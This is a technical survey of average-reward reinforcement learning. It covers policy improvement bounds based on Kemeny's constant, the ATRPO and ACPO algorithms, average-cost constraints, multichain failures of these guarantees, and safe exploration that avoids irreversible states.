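A factory machine or a set of traffic lights may run for years without a natural endpoint, so the natural measure of its policy is the average reward per step, ρ(π). The discounted bounds cannot cover this case because their penalty grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Zhang and Ross proved a separate improvement bound for the average reward. Its penalty depends on how quickly the policies' Markov chains mix, and its proof requires assumptions about those chains that the discounted proofs don't need.

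### The change in average reward

Without a discount, the total reward from a state is usually infinite. Zhang and Ross measure it relative to the average instead:

V(s) = E[ (r₀ − ρ(π)) + (r₁ − ρ(π)) + … ], starting from s

This quantity, the bias, is the extra reward that the policy collects in total because it started in s. The advantage of an action becomes

A(s,a) = r(s,a) − ρ(π) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

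These definitions rely on two assumptions. The chain must have a single recurrent class, so that the ρ(π) being subtracted is the same from every starting state. It must also be aperiodic, or the sum may not converge. For example, in a chain that alternates between two states with rewards 1 and 0, the running total alternates between ½ and 0 forever. Averaging the running totals would solve this problem, so the second assumption can be avoided.

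The performance difference identity then has a simple form:

ρ(π′) − ρ(π) = Σₛ d′(s) · A(s,π′)

Here d′ is the stationary distribution of the new policy. The identity follows from averaging the advantage formula over the new policy's states and actions. The rewards average to ρ(π′). The terms V(s′) and V(s) have the same average and cancel, because one step of the chain leaves a stationary distribution unchanged. In the first section's example, a fast step has an advantage of 0.5 over careful work, and the machine runs two thirds of the time under the fast policy. The product is 1/3, which equals the difference between the fast policy's average reward of 4/3 and the careful policy's average reward of 1.

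As in the discounted case, the available data come from the old policy's distribution d. Using d in place of d′ gives the surrogate, with an error of at most 2ε′ · TV(d′, d), where ε′ is again the largest absolute value of A(s,π′) in any state. This step needs no new assumption. Like the earlier steps, it holds if every policy's chain is aperiodic with one recurrent class, even if some states are transient.

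### How far the long-run visits can shift

It remains to bound the shift from d to d′ by the change in the policy. Since each distribution is stationary under its own chain,

(I − P′)(d′ − d) = (P′ − P)d

The discounted proof could invert I − γP′, but I − P′ has no inverse, because it sends d′ to zero. The remedy is to add a matrix that sends every probability distribution to d′. It sends the difference d′ − d to zero, so the left-hand side stays the same, and the enlarged matrix does have an inverse. This inverse, Z′, is the fundamental matrix of the new chain, and

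d′ − d = Z′(P′ − P)d

The disturbance (P′ − P)d is the same as in the discounted proof, and its L1 norm is at most twice the average TV distance between the policies. We still need to bound how much Z′ can enlarge this disturbance.

Irreducibility enters here. Zhang and Ross rewrite Z′ in terms of M(s,s′), the mean number of steps that the new policy takes to get from state s to state s′. The enlargement is then at most

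the sum of d′(s′) · M(s,s′) over all states s′ other than s

This sum is Kemeny's constant without the return to the starting state. The mean return time to s is 1/d′(s), so the return contributes exactly 1 to Kemeny's constant, and the sum is κ′ − 1 whatever s is. If some state were transient, the mean time to reach it from a recurrent state would be infinite and the argument would fail. For an irreducible chain, the result is

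TV(d′, d) ≤ (κ′ − 1) · Σₛ d(s)·TV(s)

Combining this with the surrogate's error gives the improvement bound:

ρ(π′) − ρ(π) ≥ Σₛ d(s) · [ A(s,π′) − 2(κ* − 1)ε′ · TV(s) ]

κ* is the largest Kemeny's constant of any policy. The lemma on visits needs irreducibility only for the new policy's chain, but that policy is not known in advance, so Zhang and Ross assume chain ergodicity for every policy. Apart from the scaling of the return, the bound is the same as CPO's with κ* − 1 in place of γ/(1 − γ).

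Their appendix drops the irreducibility assumption and covers aperiodic unichain problems. It replaces κ* − 1 with ζ*, the largest factor by which any policy's fundamental matrix can increase the sum of a vector's absolute entries. This factor is finite even when some states are transient, because its definition does not involve the time needed to reach them. The guarantee therefore also holds for this wider class.

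Maximising the right-hand side of either bound never lowers the average reward, by the same argument as in the discounted case. The published theorem weakens this result because it replaces ε′ with a larger quantity, the average absolute advantage of the new policy's actions, which does not shrink as the step gets shorter. As in Achiam's 2016 algorithm, the penalty can then outweigh every possible gain, so the policy never changes. If every state offers two actions with advantages of 1 and −1, this happens once κ* reaches 2. The sharper version above follows directly from the two lemmas and avoids this problem.

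### The repairable machine again

The machine from the earlier example earns 1 per working step, with breakdown probability p and repair probability q. Suppose one action always breaks a working machine and another never does, so p is the probability of choosing the first. The long-run fraction of time the machine works is q/(p + q), which is also the average reward. The table shows the effect of raising p from 0.001 to 0.002.

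| | Fast repair (q = 0.1) | Slow repair (q = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time working, before | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| Share of time working, after | 0.980 | 0.333 |
| Shift in visits | 0.0097 | 0.167 |
| Average TV distance between the policies | 0.00099 | 0.0005 |
| κ′ − 1 for the new policy, 1/(p + q) | 9.8 | 333 |
| Change in average reward predicted by the surrogate | −0.0098 | −0.25 |
| True change in average reward | −0.0097 | −0.167 |

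The operator's behaviour changes by the same small amount in both columns, but the effect on working time is 17 times as large when repair is slow. Multiplying the average TV distance by κ′ − 1 gives the shift exactly, so the lemma cannot be improved for this machine. The version for unichain problems is looser. Its factor for the new policy is 18.3 instead of 9.8 with fast repair, and 444 instead of 333 with slow repair.

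The full theorem is also looser, because it uses the largest κ of any policy. For an operator who hardly ever breaks the machine, κ − 1 is almost 1/q, which is 10 with fast repair and 1,000 with slow repair. The lemma then allows shifts of 0.0099 and 0.5 respectively. With slow repair, one of the best policies available therefore determines the worst case, because a machine that rarely changes state mixes slowly even if it is nearly always working.

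### What this means for step size

With slow repair, the average TV distance would have to be 34 times smaller than with fast repair to keep the shift in visits equally small. Since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of TV distance, the radius δ would have to be more than a thousand times smaller. In the average-reward theory, the size of a safe step therefore depends on how long the system takes to recover from a change, whereas in the discounted theory it depends on a discount factor that the designer chooses.

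This lesson is hard to apply in an algorithm because computing κ* would require the transition matrix of every policy, which Zhang and Ross call impractical for large problems. They suggest that knowing how fast a system mixes could guide the choice of δ, but in their own experiments they set δ to 0.01 for every robot.

Kemeny's constant is also an imperfect measure of mixing, because it grows with the number of states. If a chain jumps to a random one of 1,000 states at every step, its state after one step does not depend on where it started. Yet reaching a particular state takes 1,000 steps on average, so κ − 1 is 999, when a factor of 1 would be enough in the lemma. For a robot with continuous joint angles, dividing the angles more and more finely makes κ grow without limit. Dai and Gluzman proved an average-reward bound for unichain problems using an ergodicity coefficient, which avoids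 this problem.

With a trust region in place of the penalty, the worst-case fall in average reward is √(2δ)·(κ′ − 1)ε′. At δ = 0.01 this is 1.4ε′ for the machine with fast repair and 47ε′ for the one with slow repair. The corresponding discounted bound, for the scaled return at γ = 0.99, is 14ε′. The average-reward bound is a tenth of that for the fast machine and more than three times as large for the slow one. Since the average reward lies between 0 and 1, even the 1.4ε′ bound is informative only if ε′ is below about 0.7.

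Slow mixing does not always require small steps. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (Arda and Eryilmaz, 2026) studies updates that choose the action probabilities separately in each state, with a penalty on the distance from the old policy. With exact advantages, such an update keeps A(s,π′) non-negative in every state, so by the difference identity the average reward cannot fall, however large the step. Small steps are useful when the advantages are estimates, or when a neural network cannot change its behaviour in one state without affecting others.

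Arda and Eryilmaz prove that if the step size at least doubles at every update, the shortfall from the best average reward shrinks geometrically, apart from a starting constant. Each update multiplies the bound on the shortfall by 1 − 1/χ, where χ is at least 2 and at least as large as the ratio of the best policy's long-run visits to the current policy's, in any state and at any update. Their proof assumes chain ergodicity, which ensures that every policy visits every state often enough for this ratio to be finite. In a discounted problem, a designer can keep the ratio finite by starting runs from a broad distribution over states, but this does not help with average reward because the stationary distribution does not depend on where runs start. In the version that stores a separate value for each state and action, the bound on the number of samples needed contains the cube of the mixing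 time, so doubling that time can multiply the bound by eight.

### ATRPO

Zhang and Ross turned their bound into an algorithm, ATRPO, by changing how TRPO estimates advantages. After each batch, ATRPO computes the average reward ρ and subtracts it from every reward. Its value network learns the bias V from the target r − ρ + V(s′), with no discount factor. ATRPO keeps TRPO's natural-gradient step and line search. Setting the discount factor γ to 1 in TRPO would not give this algorithm, because TRPO does not subtract the average reward.

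The experiments compared the two algorithms on three simulated robots whose task was to run as fast as possible: a four-legged ant, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a humanoid. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with ten random seeds, and TRPO ran with several discount factors. The score was the total undiscounted reward earned before the robot fell or a time limit expired.

TRPO with its best discount factor matched ATRPO on the half-cheetah, but ATRPO did much better on the ant and the humanoid. On the humanoid, it scored 50.1% more than TRPO's best with a limit of 1,000 steps and 913% more with a limit of 10,000. Raising the discount factor did not reliably bring TRPO closer to the long-run goal. The best value was 0.99 for the half-cheetah and the ant but only 0.95 for the humanoid.

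Most of the gap at 10,000 steps seems to come from falls. In ten test runs with the humanoid, TRPO's policy lasted a median of 452.5 steps and an average of 883, and its longest run was 4,806. ATRPO's policy completed all 10,000 steps in every run. It stayed upright about 11 times as long on average, which is enough to account for a score ten times as high. In TRPO's best run, its humanoid was faster at first but moved erratically, while ATRPO's was slightly slower and steadier. This is what one would expect from a method that weights early and later rewards equally, although three robots are a small sample.

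### Who picks the robot up

In an endless run, a humanoid that falls and cannot get up stays on the ground forever. Because the policies choose actions with some randomness, nearly any of them would eventually make the humanoid fall, and the long-run average would then measure only the reward for lying on the ground. In training, the simulator prevented this by applying a penalty and resetting the humanoid after each fall, which provided the recurrence that the theorem assumes. A robot in a laboratory would need a person or a second machine to reset it.

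The reset also changes what the average reward measures. With a penalty of 100 per fall, one fall per thousand steps lowers the average by 0.1 per step, so the designer who sets the penalty decides how many falls a higher speed is worth. But the resets do not explain ATRPO's advantage over TRPO, because TRPO trained with the same resets in the main comparison and scored about the same when its training episodes ended at a fall instead.

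Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained four algorithms, including PPO, on five tasks without resetting the robot. In each task, the robot can in principle recover from any position. To make this true for the ant, they had to widen the range of its leg joints. They left out the hopping robot because it cannot stand up after a fall. On three of the tasks (swimming, standing up, and running with the modified ant), none of the four algorithms learned a good policy in most runs.

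They then added random resets, with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. For SAC, an algorithm that reuses old data, the margin by which the final reward exceeded that of a random policy rose by 1,384% on the swimmer, 201% on standing up and 150% on the ant. For PPO, it rose by 9%, 13% and 34%. These figures use the best of the three reset rates, which favours the version with resets, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain gains as large as SAC's.

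Training failed on the standing-up task because the robot's random exploration was too weak to get it out of a few poor positions, even though a route to better states existed. It failed on the swimmer because the recorded angle of the front segment could grow without limit. In one run the angle drifted to −50 radians within a million steps, so the network kept receiving states unlike any in its earlier data.

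A Markov chain whose angle drifts away for ever never returns to its earlier states and has no stationary distribution. When Wan and colleagues stopped counting full turns in the recorded angle, the body's dynamics stayed the same, but positions that differed only by full turns now counted as the same state. SAC's performance improved by 1,027% without any resets. The designer's choice of state description can therefore affect whether a problem has the recurrence that average-reward theory needs.

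### Can CPO limit an average cost?

A designer may also want to limit a long-run cost, such as the average wear on a motor, by keeping the average cost per step, ρ_C(π), at or below a threshold. Unlike a discounted constraint, this one gives every period the same weight. However, temporary harm does not affect the average over an infinite run, so a policy that causes a thousand accidents and then none has an average cost of zero.

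*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) lists CPO as unable to handle limits on a mean cost. It defines the mean over T steps and argues that this mean lacks the recursive equation used to train a value network. For a discounted cost, this equation sets the expected cost from now on equal to the immediate cost plus γ times the expected cost from the next state.

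Zhang and Ross dispute this. The long-run average cost has a recursive equation too, V_C(s) = E[c − ρ_C + V_C(s′)], so CPO's update works with average-cost advantages in place of discounted ones. If an update satisfies the surrogate limit and the trust region, then

ρ_C(π′) ≤ limit + √(2δ)·(κ* − 1)ε_C

where ε_C is the largest absolute average-cost advantage of the new policy in any state.

The two sides are partly discussing different things. CPO's published guarantee covers only discounted costs, as Tessler and colleagues say. Zhang and Ross are right that the method can be adapted, but their theorem assumes ergodic chains and applies to infinitely long runs. It does not cover a mean over T steps, where the expected remaining cost depends on how much time is left. Including the time step in the state gives that case a recursive equation too, so the lack of one is not a fundamental obstacle.

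Tessler and colleagues' method, RCPO, trains the policy on reward minus a multiple of the discounted cost, but adjusts the multiplier according to the measured mean cost. They prove that it reaches a policy within the limit if every local minimum of the discounted cost also satisfies the limit on the mean. In tests on six robots with a 25% limit on average motor torque, the final averages ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, and three were slightly over the limit. They did not compare RCPO with CPO, which they considered unsuitable. Zhang and Ross tested their average-cost version of CPO on the three running robots with a speed limit, and report that it enforced the limit while earning high rewards.

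### ACPO and its bound

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) developed the approach further in Average-Constrained Policy Optimization (*ACPO*). Its main update is the same average-cost version of CPO.

The recovery step is new. ACPO mixes CPO's recovery step, which lowers the predicted cost as fast as possible, with a step that lowers the reward:

x = −√(2δ) · [ t·F⁻¹b/√(bᵀF⁻¹b) + (1 − t)·F⁻¹g/√(gᵀF⁻¹g) ]

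As before, g and b are the gradients of surrogate reward and cost, and F is the Fisher matrix. The setting t is usually 0.75, and t = 1 gives CPO's step. Because of its minus sign, the reward term moves the reward further from the current policy's, although Agnihotri and colleagues present it as a way to stay close. In the earlier example with two weights, where the cost is 2 above the limit, a step with t = 0.75 lowers the predicted cost by 1.34 instead of CPO's 1.41, and the predicted reward by 0.60 instead of 0.57. Under the linear prediction, the reward term can never help with either. It might help if the cost gradient is noisy and high rewards usually come with high costs. In their tests, t = 0.75 and t = 1 worked best, but this is little evidence for the change because t = 1 is CPO's step.

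ACPO's theorem assumes chain ergodicity and gives this worst case for an update:

ρ_C(π′) ≤ limit + √( 2(δ + v²) ) · σ′ε_C

Here v is the amount by which the old policy exceeds the limit, or zero if it complies. The factor σ′, which replaces κ′ − 1, is the largest value of 1/√(1 − λ) over the new chain's eigenvalues λ other than 1. Agnihotri and colleagues describe the resulting bound as tighter and easier to compute than Zhang and Ross's.

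The repairable machine shows that this replacement is invalid. Its second eigenvalue is 1 − p − q, so σ′ is only the square root of κ′ − 1. Even with the largest σ′ of any policy, the lemma limits the shift in visits to 0.0031 with fast repair and 0.016 with slow repair, but the true shifts are 0.0097 and 0.167. Strictly, chain ergodicity requires every action to carry some risk of a breakdown, but a tiny risk hardly changes these numbers. The factor κ′ − 1 is exact for this machine, so no smaller factor can be correct.

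ACPO's bound therefore does not follow from its proof. For updates that start within the limit, restoring κ′ − 1 in place of σ′ corrects the bound and gives that of Zhang and Ross. The permitted excess is then 3.1 times as large with fast repair and 18 times as large with slow repair. Agnihotri's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, repeats the lemma and the bound unchanged.

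The experiments do not depend on the faulty lemma, because the algorithm never computes σ′. Agnihotri and colleagues tested ACPO on Gather, Circle and two traffic tasks, Grid and Bottleneck, with five runs each and δ = 0.0001. The table shows how much more average reward ACPO earned on Gather than CPO and PCPO, which projects the policy back to the limit after a reward step.

| Task | Compared with CPO | Compared with PCPO |
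|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 52.5% more | 36.1% more |
| Ant-Gather | 41.1% more | 61.5% more |

ACPO stayed close to the cost limit on Gather but violated it more on the two traffic tasks. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute this to the complex behaviour these tasks require. Versions of ATRPO and PPO with a fixed penalty on cost earned the least reward on several tasks and still exceeded the cost limits.

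The comparison with CPO and PCPO may favour ACPO. Both baselines ran with a discount factor of 0.999, chosen to approximate the long-run average. Zhang and Ross found that TRPO did best with factors between 0.95 and 0.99 even when the score was undiscounted, and Achiam and colleagues had used 0.995 for CPO. Tuning the discount factor for each task, as Zhang and Ross did for TRPO, would have made the comparison fairer.

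Later work on average costs often keeps the same assumption. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) seeks policies that stay within their limits even if the transition probabilities are somewhat wrong. It assumes that every policy's chain is irreducible and aperiodic under every set of transition probabilities it considers. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) requires only that the CMDP be weakly communicating, which allows a policy's chain to have several recurrent classes.

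## Chains with several recurrent classes: where the guarantees fail

The average-reward bounds of Zhang and Ross require every policy's chain to have a single recurrent class. One policy whose chain has several recurrent classes is enough to invalidate them, and that policy may be the best one available.

### A machine that nobody can repair

This example uses the machine from the previous section with its repair probability q set to zero. As before, a working machine earns 1 per step, and p is the probability of choosing the action that breaks it. The table shows what happens to a machine that starts out working.

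| Breakdown probability p | Expected steps until breakdown | Average reward | Discounted return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never breaks | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The average reward drops from 1 to 0 as soon as p rises above zero, because the machine eventually breaks and stays broken. The long-run visits shift entirely from the working state to the broken one, a TV distance of 1, even though the two policies differ by an average TV distance of only p. Any bound on this shift must therefore multiply the policy distance by at least 1/p, which equals κ′ − 1 = 1/(p + q) when q is zero. This factor grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the bound provides no guarantee.

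A smaller trust region doesn't help. Starting from p = 0, TRPO's limit allows any p up to about δ, and even δ = 0.00000001 allows the average reward to fall from 1 to 0. CPO measures the KL divergence in the other direction, so any rise from p = 0 would make it infinite, and p would have to stay at 0. But neural-network policies normally give every action some probability, so p starts above 0. From p = 0.000001, CPO's trust region with δ = 0.01 allows p to rise to 0.00157, which cuts the machine's expected life from a million steps to about 640.

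Policy changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose an agent in either of two rooms earns 1 for staying and 0 for moving to the other. A policy that leaves the first room but stays in the second has an average reward of 1, as does a policy that stays in the first but leaves the second. A policy that leaves both rooms moves back and forth and earns nothing. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with the same pattern of rewards, and proves that in unichain problems combining optimal policies in this way always produces another optimal policy.

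### What discounting smooths over

The discounted return of the unrepairable machine, 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), is continuous in p, which helps an algorithm to learn. With γ = 0.99, lowering p from 0.01 to 0.009 raises the return from 50.3 to 52.9, so the gradient points towards protecting the machine. The average reward is 0 for every positive p, so its gradient there is zero.

The same smoothness can hide a long-run loss. Suppose safe work earns 1 per step, while a faster method earns 1.2 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of permanently breaking the machine. At γ = 0.99, the faster method's discounted return is about 109, compared with 100 for safe work. An algorithm whose guarantee of monotonic improvement in discounted return holds exactly could therefore switch to the faster method, even though this would reduce the long-run average reward from 1 to 0.

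Zhang and Ross cite a 1962 result by David Blackwell that a policy optimal for discount factors close enough to 1 also has the best average reward. In this example, the discount factor γ must exceed 0.995. If breakdowns were ten times rarer, it would have to exceed 0.9995, so a designer who doesn't know the risk cannot tell which value is high enough. Raising γ also brings back the jump. At p = 0.001, the scaled return is 0.91 for γ = 0.99, 0.50 for γ = 0.999 and 0.09 for γ = 0.9999.

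### Regret bounds for unichain problems

Some average-reward guarantees rely on assumptions weaker than chain ergodicity. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach*, require one recurrent class per policy but allow periodic chains and transient states. Their actor-critic algorithm, NAC-B, trains a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of the policy's values (the critic). It learns from a single run without resets. It uses half of each policy's data to estimate the average reward and the values, and the other half to estimate the natural gradient. It then changes the policy's weights by a fixed multiple of the estimated gradient, with no trust region.

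The guarantee bounds regret, the total reward lost over T steps compared with always following the best available policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most a constant times √T, plus an error proportional to T if the chosen functions cannot represent the policies or values well enough. Without that error, the bound for a run 100 times as long is about ten times as large, so the bound on the average loss per step falls to about a tenth.

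NAC-B handles periodic chains by averaging over batches of about √T steps. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that the average distribution over the first t steps is within C/t of the stationary distribution in total variation distance. C is the sum of the longest expected time that any policy needs to enter its recurrent class and the largest value of κ − 1 within those classes. For the chain that swaps between two states at every step, C is ½, and after 1,001 steps the share of time spent in each state differs from one half by 0.0005.

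Transient states matter less because the chain soon leaves them. If a policy takes at most ten steps on average to enter its recurrent class, the probability that it is still outside after 1,000 steps is below 10⁻¹⁵. The proof can then treat the remaining data as coming from an irreducible chain.

The bound can still be very loose for slow chains. When no states are transient, its constant grows as the cube of κ − 1. For the repairable machine, this cube can approach 1,000 with fast repair and a billion with slow repair. Regret cannot exceed T when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even if we ignore all other constants, the bound becomes informative only after a million steps with fast repair and 10¹⁸ with slow repair.

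The theorem also assumes that the Fisher matrix is bounded away from zero. For the one-weight policy described earlier, this matrix is p(1 − p), so the assumption rules out policies that choose one action with probability close to 1.

A bound on total regret still allows a single update to make the policy worse. It also does not protect the unrepairable machine. If every permitted policy has some chance of breaking the machine, the best average reward is 0, so an operator who breaks it at the first step has no regret.

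### Policy gradients with several recurrent classes

When a policy's chain has several recurrent classes, *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) expresses the policy's average reward from each starting state as a mean of the classes' average rewards, weighted by the probability of ending up in each class. Decisions in transient states determine these probabilities, and decisions within a class determine that class's average reward.

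Lee and Ryu base their theory on this division. They consider only positive policies, which give every action some probability in every state. All positive policies allow the same transitions, so they share the same recurrent classes and transient states. Lee and Ryu prove that the average reward is continuous in the policy within this set. It can jump only where the probability of some action reaches zero, as it does for the unrepairable machine at p = 0.

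For positive policies, the performance difference identity gains a second sum:

ρ(π′) − ρ(π) = Σ d′(s)·A(s,π′) + Σ n′(s)·[ K(s,π′) − K(s,π) ]

The first sum covers recurrent states and the second covers transient ones, where n′(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the new policy. The term K(s,π′) is the long-run average reward if the agent chooses one action in s with π′ and then follows π.

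Suppose an operator can also move the working machine to light duty, where it never breaks and earns ½ per step for ever. A policy that breaks the machine with probability 0.01 and moves it with probability 0.01 has an average reward of ¼, because breaking and light duty are equally likely. If the chance of moving it rises to 0.02, the average rises to ⅓. The identity gives the same increase. Under the new policy the machine works for 33.3 steps on average. At each step, 0.01 of probability shifts from continuing, which leads to an average of ¼ under the old policy, to light duty, which leads to ½. The gain is 33.3 × 0.01 × ¼, or 0.083.

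Lee and Ryu's algorithm, α-clipped policy mirror ascent, keeps the probability of every action at or above α. In each state, it balances the predicted gain against the distance from the old policy. They prove, without assuming ergodicity, that if values are exact, no update lowers the long-run average reward, whatever the step size.

They also prove convergence to the best policy that respects the minimum α. With a constant step size, the shortfall shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the number of updates. If the steps grow fast enough, each update multiplies the bound on the shortfall by 1 − 1/C, where C is now the largest ratio between how often two permitted policies visit the same state. In the light-duty example, C is about 50 for α = 0.01 and 500 for α = 0.001, so allowing policies closer to the edge slows the guaranteed progress.

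The best positive policy may be much worse than the best policy overall. Keeping the machine working for ever is best and earns 1, but no positive policy can do this. With α = 0.01, the algorithm instead learns to move the machine to light duty almost at once, which earns an average of 0.495. Without the light-duty option, every positive policy earns 0, so they all tie for best.

Lee and Ryu prove that this gap closes in weakly communicating problems, where positive policies can come as close as desired to the true optimum. For example, if only one of two rooms gives a reward, an agent that chooses the wrong action with probability α still spends a share 1 − α of its time in the rewarding room.

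When values are estimated, an update is no longer guaranteed to improve the policy. If every estimate is within e of the true value, an update can lower the average reward by up to 2Be, where B is the largest possible total of long-run visit shares and expected visits to transient states. In the light-duty example with α = 0.01, and with runs starting equally often in each of the three states, the loss can be up to about 35e.

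Lee and Ryu still prove convergence, but their algorithm needs a simulator that can start from any state and action. Halving the target error multiplies their bound on the number of samples by 64 with growing step sizes and by 4,096 with a constant step size. Their analysis covers tabular policies, whereas Ganesh and Aggarwal's regret bound covers policies with shared weights. Neither analysis guarantees improvement at every update when the algorithm must estimate values from data. Lee and Ryu leave trust-region methods for multichain problems to future work.

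### Cost limits can require a policy that changes over time

All the policies so far have been stationary, meaning their action probabilities depend on the current state but not on the time. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2013) reviews when such policies are enough. If a discounted problem with cost limits has a solution, some stationary policy is optimal. The same holds for average costs in unichain problems, but with several recurrent classes there may be no optimal stationary policy.

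Suppose the unrepairable machine produces one unit of pollution per working step, and the expected average pollution must not exceed ½. A stationary policy with p = 0 pollutes at twice the limit, and one with p above 0 has an average reward of 0. A better policy breaks the machine with probability ½ at the first step and never breaks it afterwards. Its expected average reward and pollution are both ½. No permitted policy can do better, because reward and pollution are always equal.

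The discounted version hides this difficulty. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 50 on discounted pollution, a stationary policy with p = 0.0101 reaches the best possible return of 50. CPO could find this policy, but the machine would last only 99 steps on average.

Kallenberg gives an example with a smaller gap. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and cannot be left, and the expected long-run share of time spent there must not exceed ½. Of all runs, 3/16 start in this rewarding state and 1/4 start in a state from which they can reach it. The other 9/16 start in a third state, where the agent can either stay or move to the rewarding state. If a stationary policy ever moves from the third state, every run ends in the rewarding state, which violates the limit. If it never moves from there, the average reward is at most 7/16. The optimal policy moves from the third state with probability 1/9 at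 the first step only, which raises the average reward by 1/16 to ½.

Arie Hordijk and Kallenberg solved the general problem in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, which presents an algorithm for finding an optimal policy. Kallenberg calls the calculation prohibitive in practice because the method works through every deterministic policy. A simple remedy in the pollution example is to record in the state whether the first step has passed, so that a stationary policy can make the random choice once. The enlarged problem still has several recurrent classes, so the average-reward bounds behind ATRPO and ACPO don't cover it.

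*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on an average over many runs can conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. In the pollution example, the two conflict when a machine survives the first step, because the rest of its plan would break the limit if the limit were applied afresh.

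The conflict disappears if each run has to meet the limit with probability one. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* proves that if any policy meets such a limit, some stationary policy meets it and comes as close to the best reward as desired. In the polluting machine example, such a policy eventually breaks the machine in every run, and the average reward is 0.

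## Irreversible states during learning

A robot learning in the real world, without the exact values or simulator that Lee and Ryu's method needs, may have to enter a state to discover that it has no exit. Many exploration methods make this likely because they add a reward bonus for visiting little-known states. Their efficiency guarantees assume reachability, so an agent can recover from any mistake, but Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before exploring much.

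### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe at a chosen level q if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least q. This probability is averaged over chance events and over the agent's initial belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible transition rules.

The same return policy must work under every transition rule the agent considers possible. If the way home is either left or right and a wrong turn is fatal, knowing that a way exists doesn't help. Averaging the possible rules into a single model doesn't work either. Suppose a gate is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through, but its real chance of getting through is ½.

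Deciding whether there is a policy that is safe in this sense is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into a map. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which is met if at least one of three alternatives is true. The way home has one stage per condition, with three parallel routes, each open only if its alternative is true. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

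They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute, which subtracts a penalty from the averaged model for each uncertain move. If a move either always works or never works, and the probability that it works is p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. For a gate that is open with probability 0.8, the calculated chance of getting home is 0.6, so the calculated risk of failure is 0.4, twice the actual risk of 0.2.

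The agent first finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home. It then looks for the policy that explores most while keeping the penalised chance at or above q. This is a constrained MDP, the kind of problem CPO addresses, but it is small enough to solve by linear programming. The agent repeats the calculation after every move because each move reveals more of the map.

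Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45° but climb slopes of only up to 5°, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. The table shows how much each run reduced the entropy of the rover's height map, and so how much the rover learned about the terrain.

| Safety level q | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
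|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety condition | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Without a safety condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than half as much as even the most cautious version. A condition based only on the averaged model did as badly as no condition. These results come from a single area. The safety level also applies to each plan separately, so the risks can add up. If each plan carried an independent 2% risk of stranding the rover, it would more likely than not be stranded within 35 plans.

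Being able to return from every state is not enough if a single action can cause damage. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) also requires every visited state to have a safety value above a threshold. The agent infers these values from nearby measurements. For example, if the value at one point is 3 above the threshold and can fall by at most 1 per metre, everything within 3 metres is safe.

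An agent using the SafeMDP algorithm starts from a few states known to be safe. It enters a new state only if that state is safe and the agent can get there and back through safe states. With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof of this guarantee assumes that the outcome of every move is known in advance and that safety values vary smoothly.

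Turchetta and colleagues compared versions of the method on 120 m by 70 m of Martian terrain. A rover that checked slopes but not the way back soon reached a state with no safe route onwards. Another checked only for a way back, using a model in which every state was reachable. It crossed the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe move. A rover that checked both explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and attempted no unsafe moves. This run used less cautious settings than the theorem prescribes, so the guarantee does not strictly cover it.

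### The danger of having to try everything

An agent that stays within the safely reachable region may miss a better policy outside it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study what happens to an agent that is certain to become optimal in any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including environments that never reset and never return to the same state.

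An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, the value of its policy converges with probability one to the best value attainable from its current position. This requirement is weaker than low regret because the agent is compared only with policies that start from where it is now. An agent in a trap meets it easily, since no other policy would do better there.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for such an agent, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible, with probability one. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause it with at least a certain positive probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to bring its destruction about. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way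 to earn nearly maximal reward for ever.

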